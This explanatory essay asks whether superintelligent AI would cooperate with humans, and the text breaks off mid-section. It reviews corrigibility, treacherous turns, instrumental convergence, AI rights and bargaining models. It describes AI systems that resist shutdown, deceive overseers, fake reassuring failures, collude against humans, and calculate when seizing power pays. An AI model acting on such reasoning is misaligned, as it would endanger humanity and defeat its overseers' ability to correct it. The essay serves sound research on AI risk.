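# Would superintelligent AI be cooperative, and would early success with cooperative AI lower later existential risk?

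## What "cooperative" means and the argument under test

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every domain. None exists yet, but philosophers and computer scientists have long argued about how one would treat people. Part of the debate is whether it would work with people so that both sides gained, or take what it wanted at their expense. Another question is whether cooperative early systems would make later ones less dangerous, since the developer of the first highly capable systems and its rivals will go on to build more capable ones.

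The questions concern general superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes from the domain-specific kind in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A chess program that beats every human is superhuman in only one domain, so whether it would keep agreements is not at issue.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) defines an existential risk as one that can permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest case, but a permanent and drastic loss of prospects also counts, even if people survive it. Because the loss is permanent, Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that no level of reliability is simply good enough, though one might be for a factory. They count reliability in "nines", where a 90% chance of avoiding failure is one nine, 99% is two, and each further nine cuts the chance of failure tenfold. So it matters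 how much early success lowers the later risk, and a fall from 10% to 9% would be small.

Alignment is how much a system cares about what humans want, as shown by what it reliably does. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models the system's payoff as a weighted average of its own goal and the human payoff. The weight on the human payoff, α, runs from 0 (indifference) to 1 (perfect alignment). The definition assumes only that the system acts as if it had goals, whatever its inner life, and that those goals can differ from the ones its developers intended.

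### The prisoner's dilemma

Why cooperation is a problem at all is easiest to see in a small game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), last revised in 2025, tells it through two bank robbers, Tanya and Cinque, in separate cells. A prosecutor offers each the same deal: confess while your accomplice stays silent, and you go free while the accomplice serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences. Staying silent is the cooperative move and confessing is defection. With points in place of prison terms, and Tanya's points first in each cell, the game looks like this:

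| | Cinque cooperates | Cinque defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Tanya cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Tanya defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Cinque cooperates, Tanya gets 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If he defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. She does better by defecting either way, and so does he, so they end with 1 point each when they could have had 3. A situation like this, in which each party gains by defecting but all lose if all defect, is a social dilemma. Although mutual defection is bad for both of them, it is an equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by changing their choice alone. If only Tanya switched to cooperating, she would drop from 1 point to 0.

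Greater intelligence does not help the players reach a better outcome. In a single round, it only helps Tanya see sooner that she does better by defecting. Two other things can change the outcome, and both matter for AI.

One is repetition. John Nash, commenting on a 1950 experiment in which two people played a hundred rounds of such a game, pointed out that cooperation can be an equilibrium when play has no fixed end. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects and then always defects, and that after every round there is a chance *q* of another. A player who keeps cooperating expects a total of 3/(1 − *q*) points. A player who defects from the start gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + *q*/(1 − *q*). Cooperating yields at least as many points when *q* is at least one half. But repetition doesn't guarantee cooperation, because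 both players always defecting is also an equilibrium, since neither gains by changing alone.

The other remedy is care. If Tanya weighs Cinque's points along with her own according to Mohseni's α, then with these payoffs she cooperates whatever he does once α exceeds 0.4. (At α = 0.5, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 to her and exploiting him only 2.5.) The threshold is specific to this table, and Mohseni warns that any such figure depends on the units used to measure the two payoffs. Repetition makes defection lose Tanya points later without changing her aims, whereas care changes her aims and would still work in the last round.

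### Three relations under one word

Writers on AI use "cooperative" for at least three relations: deference to human overseers, fair dealing with humans, and cooperation with other AI systems.

"Cooperative" can mean deferential, with humans having the final say. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines a system as corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. Such a system at least tolerates attempts to alter it or switch it off. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, it repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and any new agents it builds are also corrigible. By default, a system has an incentive to resist correction, because it will achieve more of almost any goal if nobody shuts it down or replaces that goal.

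Fair dealing treats humans as parties with interests of their own. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes cooperation as the search for ways to improve joint welfare. It contrasts "vertical" coordination, where one party is clearly in charge, with "horizontal" coordination among several parties whose preferences all count. It classes alignment as vertical. When alignment succeeds, human and machine have a pure common interest, which is an edge case among problems of cooperation. A system could deal fairly without deferring to anyone. For example, it might honour its contracts and share the gains but refuse to be switched off. People can disagree about how much humans must gain for the dealing to count as fair. Mohseni requires only that both sides do better than they would have done without each other, and grants that a standard of fair division would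 judge some outcomes differently.

AI systems may cooperate with each other differently from how people do. Dafoe and colleagues expect them to communicate faster, respond strategically more quickly, and find solutions, both good and bad, that human groups would not. Whether humans should welcome this cooperation depends on its purpose. Hendrycks and Mazeika hope that cooperating systems would restrain any system that seeks power, while *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists collusion, meaning undesirable cooperation, as one way that groups of AI systems fail.

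In all three relations, the ability to cooperate is distinct from the disposition to cooperate. The ability is a set of skills, which Dafoe and colleagues sort into understanding others, communicating, making credible commitments and building institutions. The disposition is a tendency to use those skills for joint gain. Hendrycks and Mazeika's examples are helping strangers, returning help and taking an interest in whether others achieve their goals. An agent can have the skills without the tendency. Dafoe and colleagues warn that these skills can be used to exclude others and that some are close to the ability to coerce.

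Cooperation can also be a property of a whole group. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) use the word to mean the process by which a society selects good equilibria and avoids bad ones. In the repeated game, the same two players, with the same skills and aims, can settle at 3 points a round or at 1, depending on what each expects of the other. Inspecting either player alone would therefore not reveal which outcome they reach.

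The argument about later risk depends on a fairly demanding sense of "cooperative". A cooperative system acts so that other parties, including humans, also gain, even when it could take more for itself. An uncooperative system pursues its own ends at the expense of others whenever it benefits from doing so.

### Four awkward cases

A system that carries out a tyrant's every order, lets him correct it or switch it off at any moment, and helps him suppress everyone else can meet all the conditions that Soares and colleagues set. It is still not cooperative, because it leaves most of the people it affects worse off. Mohseni observes that an AI that is only a tool must be perfectly aligned with at least some human group, and that everyone else then has to deal with that group. Deference protects against mistakes in the machine's goals, but not against the goals of the person giving the orders.

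A system that keeps its agreements only while it is weak is harder to classify, because its conduct during that time may be faultless, but by the definition above it is uncooperative throughout. Bostrom (2014), in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence*, calls it a treacherous turn when such a system becomes strong enough and strikes without warning. The entry *Treacherous Turn* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, adds that an agent may cooperate at first for economic reasons, preferring mutually beneficial trade until it can take what it wants by force.

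An AI that cooperates at first and later stops need not have been plotting. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. For years it does this by being helpful, because it knows no better method. Then it becomes clever enough to think of putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain, which serves the same goal. A system might also promise good conduct with no intent to deceive and still be impossible to rely on. Mohseni takes the reason from the theory of conflict, which holds that when one side is growing stronger, the other has no good reason to believe it will keep the present bargain after the balance of power shifts.

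Two AI systems that cooperate against humans have both the ability and the disposition to cooperate, but with each other rather than with humans. Likewise, when the bank robbers Tanya and Cinque both stay silent, they cooperate perfectly, but this harms the bank and the prosecutor, whose payoffs aren't in the table. Dafoe and colleagues point out that adding a third player to a conflict usually gives two of the players a chance to cooperate, even if only against the third. A test of how well AI systems work together is therefore weak evidence of whether people would welcome that cooperation.

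Reasonable people will probably disagree about the indifferent trader, whose α is 0. It gives humans resources only in exchange for what they supply, though humans may do very well out of the arrangement. Mohseni calls a relationship that benefits both sides even if the AI cares nothing for humans an exchange mutualism, and one whose benefit depends on the AI's care a care mutualism. The trader's relationship with humans is cooperative as long as it benefits the trader, but the trader itself is not a cooperative system. It hides nothing and plans no betrayal, but like the treacherous system, it keeps to the bargain only because breaking it would leave it worse off. If that changed, it would have no reason to leave anything for the humans.

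### The argument

"Early success" means that the first highly capable systems come into wide use and stay cooperative with humans. "Later systems" are their more capable successors, together with comparable systems that other developers build afterwards. No single author states the argument from early success to lower risk in full, but one can reconstruct it from claims in the literature:

1. Developers can make early advanced systems cooperative.
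2. Those systems help to make their successors cooperative; or
3. they stop uncooperative systems that others build; or
4. their record changes what people and later systems expect and do.
5. The resulting gains exceed any danger that early success adds through speed, complacency or spread.

Therefore early success lowers later existential risk.

The conclusion does not strictly need premise (1), because it could be true that early success would lower the risk even if nobody can achieve it. But the conclusion is a reason for hope only if (1) is true. The argument needs only one of (2), (3) and (4), so refuting it at this stage means refuting all three. It also needs (5), which no other premise can replace.

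The premises come from different sources and vary in strength. Hendrycks and Mazeika come closest to stating (1) and (3). They propose research on agents with cooperative dispositions and suggest that such agents could collectively "domesticate" egoistic or misaligned ones, but they don't demonstrate that this works. For (2), Soares and colleagues require a corrigible system to build successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands, but their paper reports no design that meets this requirement together with the others. The requirement also covers only systems that the AI builds itself, not a rival's. The closest source for (4) is Dafoe and colleagues, who hold that earlier is better in cooperation research because so much cooperation rests on established norms, precedents and institutions, and because a society can lock in a poor equilibrium unintentionally.

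The premises also rely on different senses of "cooperative", and the argument fails if the meaning changes from one premise to another. A developer might establish (1) by showing that its system obeys, but that would not establish (3), because an obedient system stops only the rivals its owner wants stopped and will build an uncooperative successor if the owner asks for one. Premise (3) also requires the system to be skilled at dealing with hostile systems and to refuse to collude with them. Premise (4) is about the group, and one well-behaved system may or may not change what the group expects.

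Each danger named in (5) has a recognisable mechanism. Useful and trusted systems can speed up the development of the next ones. Bostrom describes how complacency could set in. In his scenario, everyone concludes from years of falling accident rates that smarter AI is safer, and the remaining critics lose their credibility just before it matters. Widespread use can leave people dependent on AI. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe organisations that cede control to AI systems to keep up, while humans lose the skills to manage without them.

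Some invented numbers show how these could outweigh a real gain. Suppose that without early success, one later system would arrive in some period, with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. Early success halves each system's risk to 10% but also speeds up development, so three systems arrive in that period instead. If their failures are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, which is higher than the original 20% even though each system is safer. With two systems it would be 19%, only slightly lower than the original.

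### Changing the risk and learning about it

The claim that early success would be good news for later systems can mean two things. The causal claim is that success changes the risk, through successors, protection or expectations, as in (2) to (4). The evidential claim is that success shows the risk was lower than people feared, because cooperative systems turned out to be easier to build than pessimists thought.

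Either can be true without the other. The first advanced systems might behave well for some years before their owners switch them off, and no later developer might learn from the methods or pay attention to the record. The later risk would be unchanged, but an outside observer might reasonably revise an estimate of it. Alternatively, a developer might get a cooperative system by luck, or by an effort that no competitor will repeat. This would be little evidence of how the next developer's system will behave, but if the first system can find and stop dangerous rivals, it would still lower the risk.

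A system that cooperates only while weak is a bigger problem for the evidential claim than for the other claim, because it can leave the same record as a cooperative system until it turns. People who mistake that record for proof that the danger has passed will take fewer precautions, and this complacency is a harm that must be included in (5). Bostrom also imagines an AI that does not mind being shut down, because it expects its programmers to give the next system a similar goal. It deliberately malfunctions in an interesting and reassuring way, so the engineers who study the failure believe they have learned something and trust the next system more.

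## When taking power pays more than cooperating

An AI system with an ordinary goal may benefit from more resources and less interference, and cooperation may be the best way to get them until it grows strong. It could then stop cooperating without bearing humans any ill will. In an early version of this argument, *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro held that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against modification and acquire resources, unless their designers explicitly counteract these tendencies. His usual example is a robot whose goal is to play good chess. It will play none after somebody turns it off, so he argues in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) that it should try to prevent that.

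Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that some intermediate aims help to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He calls this instrumental convergence, and lists survival, keeping final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources as such aims. He also argues that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. If so, intelligence alone would not make a system benevolent.

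A superintelligence whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi could calculate more of them with more computers. Humans take up matter and energy that could become computers, and they might also switch the machine off. Bostrom allows that someone could make promoting human welfare the best way to get more digits, and the AI would then behave well. But if it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity than from cooperating, it would stop cooperating at once, even though its goal had not changed.

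This gives the AI a reason to take power but doesn't show how strong that reason is. Bostrom adds that gathering resources may not be worth the effort for an agent with no easy way to do it, and that equally powerful rivals complicate the agent's choice in ways nobody fully understands.

### Comparing cooperation with conflict

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considered an AI that might be able to defeat humanity but could not be confident of it. Such an AI has to compare what it expects to gain by cooperating with what it expects to gain from an attack that might fail. A lower chance of success therefore reduces the danger in two ways, because an attack is less likely to work and the AI has less reason to launch one.

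Suppose an AI that doesn't care about humans can either cooperate and receive 30% of the world's resources for certain, or attack to try to take all of them. If total control is worth 1 to it and a failed attack is worth 0, the expected value of attacking is *p*, its chance of winning. An AI that values resources linearly, so that twice as much is twice as good, values 30% at 0.30 and attacks when *p* exceeds 0.30. If the AI's value is instead the square root of its share, the first resources matter most to it. It values 30% at about 0.55, so it attacks only when *p* exceeds 0.55. With a 40% chance of winning, the linear AI would attack and the other would cooperate.

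The table below shows the thresholds for other offers, calculated in the same way. Each figure is the chance of success above which the AI would attack, so an AI with a threshold of 1 never gains by attacking. The last column adds an AI with a satiable goal, which values resources in proportion to its share up to 20% of the total and gains nothing from more.

| Share offered to the AI | Linear value | Square-root value | Satisfied at 20% |
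|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.77 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1 |

Shulman makes two suggestions in case nobody can build robustly safe AI. Developers could build systems whose demands take few resources to satisfy, and humans could credibly commit to an arrangement that narrows the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it would get by winning. Both raise the chance of winning an AI would need before it attacks. Credibility matters because cooperation is worth half as much to an AI that sees only an even chance of receiving the promised 30% and expects nothing otherwise. The linear AI then attacks if its chance of winning is above 0.15, and the square-root AI if it is above 0.27.

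Growing capability raises *p*. As a crude model, let the AI's chance of winning equal its share of the two sides' combined strength. If humans offer 30% of the resources, the linear AI attacks once it has about 43% of humanity's strength, and the square-root AI once it has about 121%. At nine times humanity's strength, *p* is 0.9 and both attack. To prevent this, humans would have to offer the linear AI at least 90% of the resources and the square-root AI at least 81%. At 99 times humanity's strength, those figures rise to 99% and 98%. Humans could still prevent an attack, but they would have to keep offering more as the AI grew stronger. The satiable AI is the exception, since 20% satisfies it however strong it becomes.

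Such a goal might not be fully satiable. Bostrom imagines an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to check the count, as long as it didn't have to give up anything it cares about. The offer might then be worth 0.999 to it instead of 1. It would still cooperate if an attack had a 1% chance of failing, but it would attack if victory were certain.

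An AI that looks ahead also has to choose when to attack. If it has a 20% chance of success today, expects a 90% chance in two years, and cares little about the delay, it does best to cooperate now and attack later, which would be a treacherous turn. But an AI that expects its developer to replace it soon has less to gain by waiting, and might try to take power even at poor odds.

### Carlsmith's conditions

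All this assumes an AI that plans and weighs its options. In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the conditions an AI must meet before it goes rogue, by which he means seeking power in problematic ways that nobody intended. The conditions concern the AI's agency, motivation and incentives.

To meet the agency conditions, an AI must be able to make plans and choose among them, and its plans must drive its behaviour. It must be coherent enough to carry out a plan, and it must consider taking power as an option. Its motivations must include at least a little concern for outcomes in the world, over a period long enough to gain power and then use it. For example, an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from extra computers but not have time to hack into them.

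The incentive condition is that going rogue looks better to the AI overall than its best alternative. Carlsmith illustrates it with an employee who could try to steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system, with a 50% chance of getting away with it. Whether she tries depends on what he calls satisfaction (how content she is with her job), ambition (how much she wants $10 million if she must spend it on the run), inhibition (how much she minds lying and stealing), and failure aversion (how much she fears getting caught).

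In the linear AI example, satisfaction was 0.30, ambition was 1, and the other two were zero. If failure is worth −0.5 to the AI, perhaps because humans would undo its earlier work, its threshold rises from 0.30 to 0.53. If its dislike of the necessary deception also lowers the value of any attempt by 0.2, the threshold rises to 0.67.

But failure aversion stops mattering as *p* approaches 1. Inhibition would still count, though Carlsmith points out that an AI with very many routes to power can probably find one that its scruples don't rule out. An aversion to lying rules out only the routes that require lying, while an aversion to ruling over people would rule out far more. If the AI would give up almost nothing by taking over and would almost certainly succeed, even a slight preference for having taken over is enough to motivate it.

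Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for catastrophe concentrate on the special case in which an AI has what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. He finds it worryingly plausible, but not obvious, that the first superintelligence would have such a lead if capabilities rose very fast, because many slightly weaker AI systems would already exist and could help guard against it. Where takeover is hard, anyone who predicts an attempt has to show that the AI's ambition would outweigh its satisfaction, inhibition and fear of failure.

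People reduce crime both by shaping motives (they teach children that stealing is wrong) and by limiting options (they make theft hard to get away with). Carlsmith expects a similar combination to remain useful for AI, especially for systems that are not yet fully superintelligent. An early system might therefore cooperate partly because its other options are poor, while a later system with the same motives would have better ones.

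### From useful power to catastrophic power

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals, but doubts that catastrophe follows. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims, which come to this when applied to power:

- **Goal Realization:** power would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
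- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad observes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. So Goal Realization can be true of an agent that never does anything terrible. The argument for existential risk depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and he finds no good argument for it.

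Several researchers have tried to show mathematically why agents would tend to seek power. The best-known theorems, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, concern agents that move between states and collect rewards. In a toy version, an agent can end up switched off or in one of three other states that it can reach only by staying on. If the four states have different values, assigned at random, "off" is the best state in only a quarter of the possible assignments, so the agent does better to avoid shutdown in the other three quarters. Turner and colleagues prove far more general results of this kind, and conjecture that optimal behaviour would tend to include accumulating resources at the expense of other agents.

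Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering humanity, and that the conjecture needs an argument the theorems don't provide. As a counterexample, he replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, called Dreamland, where the agent can only do things like count sheep and which it can never leave. When the toy version has seven Dreamland states and the same three outside, the best state lies in Dreamland in 70% of shuffles. If the counting method is sound, developers can neutralise most agents by telling them about Dreamland. But a sensible agent might value all the Dreamland states about equally, because they are much the same, and in that case counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

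In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney partly defends the idea that power is a convergent goal. He treats power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose it than the other. If that position extends the range in every direction, the agent will almost surely choose it and will accept at least a small risk to get it.

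Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. Neither option then gives more power than the other in this sense, so the theory predicts little. Tarsney thinks it predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome would have every option that any other position could offer.

Tarsney's result makes the case of a near-certain takeover more worrying, but it concerns agents with random goals, and developers do not choose goals at random. The remaining question is how badly training could distort a system's goals. Thorstad points out that a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. A dangerous system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care about something else enough to outweigh it.

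An AI can refrain from taking power even if it cares only a little about humans. Suppose that victory is certain and that the linear AI's alternative is to take 30% and leave humans 70%. Suppose also that it gives the human payoff a weight of α, as in Mohseni's model, and its own payoff a weight of 1 − α. If defeat leaves humans with 0, the AI holds back once α exceeds 0.5. If disempowerment is so bad for humans that their payoff is −10 on the same scale, any α above about 0.06 is enough. But such a small weight is enough only if the AI counts the loss as humans would, and faulty training might distort how it values that loss.

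Thorstad thinks that advanced systems would understand enough to avoid such mistakes. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would consider giving every human tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. Its answer is good evidence that the model can state the moral objection, but weaker evidence that a system with real power would act on it. Thorstad grants that a system that intended to disempower people would be unlikely to announce its plans.

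### Weak agents and slightly wrong values

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) questions whether advanced systems would pursue goals in a way that makes them dangerous. An agent that always maximises some fixed measure of value will usually have a reason to control anything that affects that measure. But a machine can reliably push towards an outcome without maximising such a measure. Grace calls these machines weak pseudo-agents. She imagines a household robot made of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It might keep a house tidy for years without looking for new ways to do so or trying to control the neighbourhood. She adds that if strong maximisers are hard to use without great damage, customers have a reason to prefer something weaker, much as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the firm's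 success in unforeseen ways.

However, the market may demand more agency than this. Carlsmith notes that developers are already trying to build systems that could complete a week-long coding project or run a company, which requires planning and follow-through. He thinks existing AI agents already meet many of the agency and motivation conditions. But he sees no strong commercial case for systems that optimise over an unlimited future, so Grace may still be right that systems can be useful with far more limited goals.

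Grace's other objection concerns how closely an AI's values must match human values. People's values differ, probably even after long reflection, so "human values" cover a range, and an AI with values within that range would be no worse a ruler, on average, than other people. Some writers hold that value is fragile, because leaving out a single component, such as boredom, could produce a future in which one perfect moment repeats for ever. Grace replies that a face without a nose also looks badly wrong, but systems trained on photographs of faces almost never leave out the nose. One would expect such omissions from somebody writing values down from memory, but AI systems learn from examples.

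Grace concedes that training might accidentally produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended values, in which case its real values could be almost anything. She also argues that incentives can keep systems with a wider range of values in line, as they do with most selfish or even evil humans, but she expects that range to be smaller for more capable creatures. It would shrink because, as in the threshold example, an offer that satisfies a weak AI may not satisfy a stronger one with the same values.

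### Would a superintelligence leave people alone?

Another objection comes from biology. Species with conflicting interests seldom wipe each other out. Some benefit one another, as bees and humans do through pollination. Others keep apart. People could perhaps exterminate jellyfish, for example, but it is easier to swim somewhere else. Most commonly, the stronger species ignores the weaker one, as humans ignore plankton. An AI with goals unlike ours might likewise trade with humans, avoid them or ignore them. On this view, greater capability does not make conquest more likely, because it also makes avoidance and cooperation easier.

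A stronger party's indifference gives a weaker one little protection when both want the same land or energy. People who cleared rainforests had nothing against most of the species that lived there. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, describes a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares that formalizes this. Their agent divides resources among the regions of a universe. If it is indifferent to a region, it strips that region whenever doing so yields a net gain. If it cares about the region only up to a limit, it still strips it when the benefit elsewhere exceeds that limit. Anyone who expects a superintelligence to leave humans alone must therefore argue that taking what humans have would not be worth it.

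Thorstad finds this plausible but unsurprising, and compares it to grinding coffee beans every morning because he cares little for their welfare. He replies that the model gives no reason to expect the agent to care so little about the human region. Designers choose how much weight the agent gives that region, and would presumably make it large. This is a fair criticism of the model as a proof of doom. But it defends cooperation by assuming that the AI would care about humans, so it doesn't support the claim that an indifferent AI would be harmless.

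Greater capability may reduce the resources lost to both coexistence and conquest, as the objection says, but it does not reduce the share that humans keep, and that share can make conquest the better option for the AI. Suppose that under coexistence humans keep 5% of the resources and precautions and negotiation use up another 5%, while conquest would use up 20%. The AI gets 90% from coexistence and 80% from conquest, so it leaves people alone. If greater capability cuts both losses to a tenth, the AI gets 94.5% from coexistence and 98% from conquest. The result changes if humans produce more for the AI than they consume, which depends on whether they would still have anything to trade.

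### Instrumental reasons to cooperate

Cooperation is useful for many goals. Large projects need partners, and partners prefer those who keep their word, so powerful AI systems with different goals might all conclude that they should cooperate. Bostrom describes how an agent may miss out on good deals because others cannot trust it, which gives it a reason to make keeping its commitments one of its final goals and to let others verify the change. Such an agent would keep its promises even when it could gain by breaking them.

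An agent has the most reason to make such a change when its partners are worth having and can check that the change is real. Other advanced AI systems are likely to meet both conditions better than humans do. Bostrom has in mind agents that can enforce deals with one another by flexibly and transparently rewriting their own goals, which people cannot do. Carlsmith adds that several AI systems might join in a bid for power because they share long-term goals, or because each expects to gain from a deal.

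A deal between AI systems could make conquest worthwhile even when no single system would attempt it alone. Suppose humans offer 30% of all resources to each of two AI systems that value resources linearly. If each has a 25% chance of seizing everything alone, both would cooperate with humans. But if together they have a 70% chance and would split the winnings equally, each expects 35% from joining the other, which is more than humans have offered. The better the two systems are at trusting each other, the more likely they are to attack.

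## Whether trade and mutual dependence would keep a superintelligence cooperative

An AI that cares nothing for humans may still deal peacefully with them, as an indifferent trader, if it gains more from trading with them than from taking what they have. If trade were enough to keep such an AI peaceful, people could live safely alongside a superintelligence even if nobody had given it the right goals.

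### The case for trading with AI

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson argued for relying on law instead of shared goals. As Mohseni recounts the argument, a law that all parties accept matters most because it lets humans live on retirement income from what they own.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, ask which laws would help. Under current law an AI system is its developer's property. The developer has good reason to shut down or retrain a system whose goals only partly match its own, and the system has good reason to resist, so each side does best by attacking. They give the game these payoffs, with the AI's first in each cell:

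| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. An obvious remedy is to give the AI a right not to be deleted. Humans could still make it work for them, but they would have to treat it better. Salib and Goldstein model this by moving 1,500 points from humans to the AI in the lower left cell, where humans exploit the AI and it obeys. The AI then gets 1,500 if it obeys and 1,000 if it fights, while humans get 3,500 if they exploit it and 3,000 if they leave it alone. In this model, humans are safe only while they exploit the AI, because an AI they left alone would gain by attacking.

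This peace is also fragile. If an unopposed attack is worth 3,999 points instead of 5,000, no transfer can keep the peace, because the AI needs more than 1,000 points to prefer obedience and that leaves humans with less than 3,000. The AI would also have reason to doubt that humans would keep their promise, since every point it receives comes out of their total.

Contracts benefit both sides. For example, humans might supply computing power in exchange for a cure for a cancer. Salib and Goldstein would therefore let AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. A contract not to destroy each other would be unenforceable, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach. But courts can enforce small deals, and the prospect of more deals gives both sides a reason to keep the peace. Property also gives the AI something to lose, so the threat of a fine can deter it.

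Whether trade keeps a superintelligence cooperative depends on how much the trade is worth to it. Suppose an AI gains 300 points a year from trade, and each year there is a 95% chance that the trade continues for another. It expects 6,000 points in total, which is more than the 5,000 it would get from a successful surprise attack. If trade brings only 200 points a year, it expects 4,000 and does better to attack.

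Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AI systems of moderate power, which could do great harm but would run a serious risk in an all-out conflict. They accept that a system strong enough to overpower humanity reliably might need nothing from it. But because of comparative advantage, they don't think this would be true of every superintelligence. An AI that is better than people at every task may still gain by paying them to do the less valuable ones, so that it can use its limited computing power for more valuable work.

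Barnett (2024) favours similar rights in *Consider granting AIs freedom*. An AI that expects its owners to shut it down if they discover its real goals has a motive to hide them. Being able to pursue those goals legally would weaken that motive. He imagines a system of roughly human ability that wants only paperclips. If it stole them, it might be switched off and make none, so it does better to buy them.

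He also doubts that the danger must grow with AI's power. As humans lose influence, harming them becomes easier but less useful, because they are less of an obstacle. Hunter-gatherers almost never threaten anyone's plans today, though they might if they controlled the world's major governments. Barnett expects humans to fare better than the wild animals people harm when clearing land, because humans can negotiate and might enhance their own abilities. AI systems may also want a norm that protects weaker agents, since each could one day be weaker than its successors.

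Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in the discussion under Barnett's post that whatever the law forbids, some AI will gain by breaking it. A paperclip-making AI does better with property than without, but it might do better still if it secretly started a pandemic. Humans could pay it not to, but that would be extortion, and the terms would get worse as humans had less to offer and less power to resist. Eventually the AI systems might offer humans a painless death in return for not fighting. Barnett replied that he didn't think extortion would leave humans worse off than if AI had never existed, because AI would add so much to total wealth, though he acknowledged that he had not fully defended this claim.

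### A model of the bargain

Mohseni tests that claim with a model in which humans and AI divide one unit of resources. Apart from the AI's alignment, α, its main quantities are these:

| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Capability, κ | What the AI produces, measured by its own goal, from each unit of resources |
| Independence, θ | The fraction of its productivity that the AI keeps without human support, from 0 to 1 |
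| Cost of conflict for humans, δ | The fraction of their pre-AI payoff that humans lose if bargaining fails |
| Cost of conflict for the AI, γ | The output the AI loses if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the most it could produce |
| Bargaining power, *p* | The AI's other advantages, such as patience, speed and the ability to commit itself |

If humans hold a share *x* of the resources, their payoff is 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *s* is how productive the resources are when humans use them. Each addition to their share is worth less than the last. Before AI, humans held everything and *s* was 1, so their payoff was about 0.63, which is the pre-AI baseline. If AI makes resources five times as productive, humans need only a fifth of them to match that baseline.

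The AI reaches full productivity only if humans hold enough resources to keep up the labour, institutions and infrastructure behind its supply chain. Suppose that takes 30% of all resources, and that an AI with no concern for humans could produce 100 units of whatever it wants if it had all the resources and full human support. At an independence of 0.5, it would produce 50 units alone. If it leaves humans 30%, it produces 70 with the rest, and humans have more than the fifth they need, so both sides gain. At an independence of 0.8, it would produce 80 alone but only 70 with human help, so it has no reason to leave humans that 30%. The AI does equally well either way at an independence of 0.7.

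In general, exchange can leave both sides better off only if θ is below 1 minus the larger of two shares: the share humans must hold for the supply chain to work, and the share they need to be as well off as before. This condition does not depend on the AI's capability. An AI ten times as capable would compare 500 units with 700, or 800 with 700, and make the same choices. So a superintelligence could have good reason to trade, as long as it still depended on people.

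Neither comparative advantage nor competition among AI systems for human partners removes the limit. Comparative advantage means that humans add something to the AI's output, so θ is below 1, but what they add must also be worth more than the share they need. Competing bids raise the human share, but only up to 1 − θ. If the AI's independence, θ, is 0.6, for example, no bidder would leave humans more than 40%.

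### Worse off by agreement

Humans and a superintelligence may fail to reach a deal even when one exists that is good for both. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if bargaining failed, called its disagreement point. For humans this can be less than they had before AI, because a breakdown could cost them land, energy or lives.

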